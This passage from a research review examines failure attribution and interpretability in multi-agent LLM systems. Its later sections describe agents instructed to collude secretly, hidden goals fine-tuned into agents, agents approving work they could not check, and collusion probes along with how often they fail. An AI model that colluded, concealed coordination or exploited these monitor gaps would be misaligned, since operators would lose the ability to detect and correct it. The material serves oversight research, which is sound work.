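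Identifying the right step is therefore quite useful when the diagnoser also knows what the agent should have done there. The score doesn't measure these two abilities separately. It also doesn't measure how well the method works for a team, where other agents would receive the corrected message and might misread it.

In one failed run, an agent that had to compensate a customer for late deliveries sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, which raised the number of successful continuations from one out of five to four or five. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the number from three to none. By the usual definition, the decisive error would be at step 34 or earlier, although correcting step 43 worked better.

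Agreement with a label is therefore a poor guide to how useful a diagnosis is. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis used the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra chose that step on 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but came eighth for repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether CoLFA's diagnoses lead to successful repairs.

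### Attribution as a signal for improvement

Some systems already use attribution to decide what to change. ContextEvo, the method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), improves the rules that determine what information an agent sees. An analysis agent checks whether a failure arose because information was missing, degraded, buried or mixed with irrelevant material. If the logs are inconclusive, the method keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits only what the model sees there, and compares the model's choices with and without the edit. It then changes the rule responsible. This changes the program around the model, as GEPA's prompt revisions do, but does not train the model's weights.

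LEAD-RL comes closer to training on attributions, because its judge's labels for the subagents' reports decide which subagents share in the team's credit. The step-level methods described here could supply similar labels, but their error rates would matter more than in debugging, where an engineer who checks the wrong step first loses some time. If training penalised only the step identified by the diagnosis, and the diagnosis had CoLFA's accuracy of 46.7%, more than half of the penalties would fall on a step other than the one labelled as the cause. Training with any judge that reads the agents' messages could also teach the agents to write messages that avoid blame.

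Replay offers a safer signal because it measures the effect of a correction. A successful repair yields two actions from the same state, one of which leads to success more often. Optimas trains its local rewards on such pairs. But five continuations per action give only a rough comparison, because if the true success rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

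## Is a system of separate agents easier to understand than a single network?

Engineers can attempt failure attribution in a team of agents because the team leaves a readable log, whereas a single network leaves only long lists of unlabelled numbers. Some researchers therefore see dividing a system into separate parts as an advantage in itself. Whether they are right depends on how closely the agents' messages match the computation that produces the result.

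### Supervising steps instead of results

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argues for building systems from readable parts. Training an outcome-based system may change any part of it in whatever way improves the final results. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that fail the check and summarise the rest. A person could check any of these steps without already knowing whether the supplements would help.

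One advantage of this approach is that it works where there are no results to learn from, as with the effects of a policy over thirty years. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The other advantage is safety. A system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure without doing what its designers wanted, and Ought expects this to become dangerous as systems grow more capable.

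A system with separate parts can still be hard to understand if those parts are trained together. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, consists of three networks. One turns observations into an internal state, one predicts how an action changes that state, and one estimates the state's value and the best next moves. Training adjusts all three together to earn rewards and be consistent with one another, so the internal state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise on the board, even though the second network looks like a model of the game. Ought expects parts that start out meaningful to drift from their original meaning in any system that optimises them for the overall result.

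Breaks in the gradient don't prevent this drift. When a planner and solver share a reward, the planner gets as much reward for a hint that only the solver can interpret as for one that a person could follow. Ought classifies policy gradient methods as outcome-based, which would make most of the training methods for teams outcome-based. LEAD-RL is only partly outcome-based, because its judge also labels the subagents' reports.

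A commenter on Ought's post doubted that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. Someone who knows what a network learned to achieve, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of hand-written code. It is also easier to search automatically for inputs that make the network fail. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the desired outcome. This argument is strongest when the system's use resembles its training. Someone replied that a system optimised only for results may behave badly in situations that training did not cover.

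Another objection is that builders will be under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its result. Ought suggests that a process-based system could resist this pressure with an evaluator that rejects any change that would blur a component's role. But someone has to decide to include the evaluator, and Ought concedes that it protects only individual systems. Cost may be a stronger reason to keep systems modular. A company that makes robotic arms can combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many customers then share the cost of training each one. Teams built from closed models already work this way. Their roles come from prompts and scripts that people can read, although optimising a prompt for its score can leave false statements in it.

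### Plans stored as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related argument about language agents. A language agent calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its observations, beliefs, goals and plans in a file as ordinary sentences. These sentences affect the agent's behaviour because the surrounding program selects relevant ones, asks the model for a plan and has the agent follow it. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, one such agent woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking residents to vote for him.

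The argument distinguishes two levels. The personal level consists of the beliefs, goals and plans in the file, which anyone can read. The subpersonal level is the network that writes them, which remains opaque. We likewise explain people's actions by their reasons without understanding their neurons. A monitor, perhaps a less capable AI, could search the stored plans for dangerous ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI by about a factor of ten. In their two worked examples, an initial estimate of 10% falls to 1.9% in one and 0.05% in the other.

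These reductions depend on the stored plan guiding the agent. A sufficiently advanced model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its outputs control an agent. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing it into the memory file, where people could read it. They wrote this when GPT-4 was state of the art, and developers have since trained models specifically to act as agents, as Moonshot did with the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5. The claim about what the model knows therefore no longer holds in general. The point about memory still applies to agents with fixed weights that store everything as text.

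A written plan can also misstate the reasons for a choice. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at an answer, models sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that designers would not put such hints in an agent's prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried similar prompts. In a team, however, any message can act as a hint, and a solver that reads "the answer is probably B" from another agent is in much the same position as the models Turpin and colleagues tested.

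Both arguments also assume that capable agents will keep dividing their work into steps that people can follow. Sceptics expect developers to train agents increasingly on whole tasks, which rewards planning inside the network but not keeping the text readable. Others reply that models learned to reason in steps by imitating human writing and will probably keep this habit when trained on results. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This supports the sceptics, but it concerns reasoning within a model more than messages between agents, which still have to contain whatever the receiver needs from the sender.

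### Measuring a message's influence

Reading a message shows what the sender wrote, but not whether the receiver used it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) describes this difference using two terms from earlier work by Lowe and colleagues. *Positive signalling* means that the message carries information about the sender, and *positive listening* means that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Lowe and colleagues showed in 2019 that common measures of communication can indicate signalling when there is no listening.

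To test for listening, an engineer reruns the receiver with a different message while keeping its weights, its other inputs and its way of choosing tokens the same. Let P(*y* | *m*) be the probability that the receiver gives output *y* after message *m*. A simple measure of influence is then

½ Σ |P(*y* | *m*) − P(*y* | *m*′)|,

where *m*′ is the replacement message and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The measure is 0 if the change makes no difference and 1 if the two messages never lead to the same output. For the solver in the running example, counting only whether its answer is right, the influence of sending A instead of B is 0.4. This is the same gap between success rates that the planner's gradient needs.

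The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Deleting the message shows the effect of receiving any message at all. Replacing it with a message about another problem keeps the format and approximate length but removes the relevant content. Zhang and Emu use both to divide the total gain in accuracy *U* into two parts:

*U*(own) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(own) − *U*(other)].

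Here "own" is the message about the current problem and "other" is a message about a different problem. They applied this comparison to latent messages, but it also works for text. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, messages about the current problem raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only the remaining 6.67 points depended on the message's information about the current problem.

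On GSM8K, the same model's messages lowered accuracy by only 1 point because two effects nearly cancelled. Messages about other problems lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and relevant content raised it by 5.17. With Qwen3-8B, the estimates of both effects changed sign. The GSM8K tests used only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but you can't tell from a team's overall accuracy whether its agents are using one another's work.

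### Messages with too little or too much influence

Teams of agents can do without much of their communication. *AgentSoV* (2026) describes methods that learn which agents or connections to remove without harming the team's performance, but their success reveals little about why any particular message was redundant. The receiver may have already known the content or ignored it. Reinforcement learning can also produce redundant messages, as when one of ReMA's agents began sending blanks. An engineer who reads a sensible but redundant message in the log could easily mistake it for the reason behind the answer.

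Other messages have more influence than they should. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) tested teams in which two specialists and a coordinator prepare advice for a fourth agent, the executor. The simulated office tasks include making payments and managing accounts. The executor chooses one of three scripts: check that a requirement such as an approval is in place and then act, act immediately, or do nothing. Zhu generated the advice once and kept it fixed. The executor then received the real advice, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. A program checked the resulting state to determine whether the executor had broken a rule.

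In one group of tasks, the executor could find a safe way to proceed without help. When a requirement was not met, it broke a rule in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with no message. The content of the advice therefore added 16.4 percentage points, and receiving a message at all added about 4. In another group, the executor needed the advice to learn how to check the requirement, and the real advice raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message.

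Zhu designed the tasks to create these two situations, so the figures don't measure how often teams fail in practice, but they do show that blocking messages is not a general safety measure. The harm also depended strongly on whether the coordinator recommended a check or immediate action, and anyone reading the message could have seen which one it recommended.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies this problem by varying whether a receiver has its own evidence and whether it sees another agent's message. The paper uses *substitution* to mean that a receiver that would have been right alone switches to the specific wrong answer in the message. A receiver that could freely ignore bad messages would do no worse with them than without them.

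*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the current temperature. Without a message from the sending agent, the receiving agent correctly chose the weather tool. When the sender wrote that the tool had already run and that the next step was to read its output, the receiver followed this plausible but wrong advice. The bad advice is easy to see in the log, but only a run without it shows that the receiver would otherwise have chosen correctly.

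### Looking inside the agents

Messages also leave out whatever happens inside each model. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider which methods for explaining a trained network could help with teams. Probes carry over directly, because an engineer can apply them to one agent at a time, and so do several other tools:

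- *Feature importance* estimates which parts of the input affected the output.
- *Steering* changes the activations along a chosen direction to alter the behaviour.
- *Circuit analysis* traces the components that carry out a computation.

Some questions arise only with several agents, such as which agents play the same role, how much each contributed, what their learned messages mean and how a large group coordinates. Poupart and colleagues suggest adapting the existing tools, for example by comparing internal representations to find agents with similar roles. They report no experiments, and they caution that such explanations can mislead and that no correct explanation is known to check them against.

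In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue that studying agents separately can't explain failures that develop between them. They propose measuring individual agents, their interactions and the system as a whole. In their hypothetical example, two agents convince each other to exclude a group of people from a forum, and the cause is an attention head in one model that copies the other agent's harmful words. To find it, a researcher would have to trace those words from one model's output into the other's internal computation.

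Even a single agent is hard to understand with current tools. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied why a web agent running on Qwen2.5-7B tries to use buttons and search boxes that don't exist. The agent received a list of the available actions on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 choices were not on the list. A probe could predict these errors before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 0.80. This means that the probe scored a random error above a random valid choice 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

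Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid choices but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. Applied to all these choices, it would reduce the invalid share from 32.6% to about 10%, although a valid action isn't necessarily useful. The explanation remained incomplete. Steering lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions, and adjusting specific attention heads and layers corrected at most 8.9% of the errors.

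Aghzal and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the assumption that two runs differing in one detail stay comparable, since researchers usually isolate a cause by comparing such runs. An agent that makes a different choice sees a different page next, so the runs are no longer comparable after one step. The problem is greater in a team, where a changed message can affect every later agent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets the agents continue from the changed choice, as C3 does. It also notes that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

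### Probes that look for collusion

Probes could be especially useful where agents conceal something from one another and from the operator. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a test set for detecting secret collusion. In its main part, four agents discuss a decision and vote between two options. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and each runs once with collusion and once without. In the collusion runs, two agents have a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards a given option without revealing that they are working together.

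Rose and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the colluding agents' activations from those of honest agents. It gives agent *j* the score

*s*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ · *d*,

where *z*ⱼ is the agent's standardised activation and *d* is the direction that best separates the two groups. A monitor then has to combine the agents' scores, because it doesn't know who might be colluding. Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1. One method takes the highest, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two, which gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. Rose and colleagues tested five methods, and the best one varied with the model and the task.

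Across four open models, the main test gave an AUROC of 1.00. Without further training, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game with two colluding players. The probes did less well on varied tasks that included sabotaging a code review and manipulating a share price. With a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the best method caught 38% of the collusion runs for Llama-3.1-70B. There were only 36 honest runs, so even one false alarm would have exceeded 1%.

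All of these colluders were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tested agents that had no instructions to collude. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.728. A language model that read the agents' justifications and reflections found stated collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement.

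### Does the probe detect a decision or an instruction?

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, identify a flaw in the main NARCBench test. Every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instructions. To separate collusion from the instructions to collude, they added agents that received the same instructions and refused. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B.

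NARCBench's method was no better than guessing at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose negative examples included refusers and other innocent agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But a refuser's prompt contains an extra sentence saying that the agent has decided not to take part, and the probe could have learned to detect that sentence. When they removed the instructions and private messages and reran the model on the agents' public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

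The researchers used another set of agents to test whether the activations reflect a decision. These agents all received the collusion instructions and were told they could choose whether to join. The researchers labelled 1,802 as joining and 560 as refusing. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the presence of the instructions, since both groups received them. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

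| Comparison | NARCBench method | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with instructions | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice, joiners and refusers | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal trained into the weights, compared with honest training | Not reported | 0.995 | 0.928 |

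The result of 0.73 suggests that the activations contain some information about the decision itself. The fall to 0.61 may also overstate the role of the instructions, because removing them gives the probe unfamiliar input. In repeat tests with a code-review task and two other models, the probe trained with refusers still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 without the instructions.

For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies so that they pursued the colluders' goal even though their prompts didn't mention collusion. Both probes ranked these agents well above honest ones, but neither was reliable as an alarm. With the threshold from the earlier tests, the probe trained with refusers flagged every run that contained fine-tuned agents, but also 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with fine-tuned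 agents. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have reacted to some trace of the training replies other than collusion.

The timing of the test also matters. NARCBench's main test scores a run after the vote. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Before the vote, with a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the free-choice probe caught 45% of attempts. The probe trained with refusers caught 86%, largely because it detected the instructions. Detecting instructions can still be useful when the monitor can't read the prompts, for instance when an attacker has inserted an instruction into an agent's input.

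There is also some evidence that the models use what the probe detects. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not lower it. However, adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude.

### What the boundaries between agents make visible

If agents communicate only through text, the log contains all the information that passed between them. When one agent reports a population figure that appears in none of its inputs, an engineer can conclude that the agent recalled the figure from training or made it up. A single model that writes out its reasoning also produces readable text, but its later steps can use internal values from earlier steps as well as the text. Separate agents cannot use each other's internal values unless they share a cache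 or exchange other latent messages.

An agent's role is only partly visible. Its prompt shows what the designer wanted it to do, which may not be what it learned to do. Its permissions limit its actions regardless of what it has learned, so a checker without permission to edit files can't change them.

Engineers can also intervene at each boundary between agents by holding back a message, replacing it or requiring a check before an agent acts on it. In Zhu's tests, masking the advice or delivering it only after the executor had committed to an action reduced violations in tasks the executor could manage alone. Engineers still need to know what the receiving agent needs in order to decide which messages to block.

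The boundaries between agents show much less about what happens within each model. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes can examine what happens inside a model, but they don't work on closed models.

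Understanding each agent separately does not explain how the team behaves. Two copies of the same model can make the same mistake without communicating, and an agent that answers correctly alone can answer incorrectly after reading another agent's message. Testing ten agents individually takes ten tests, but testing every group of two or more would take another 1,013.
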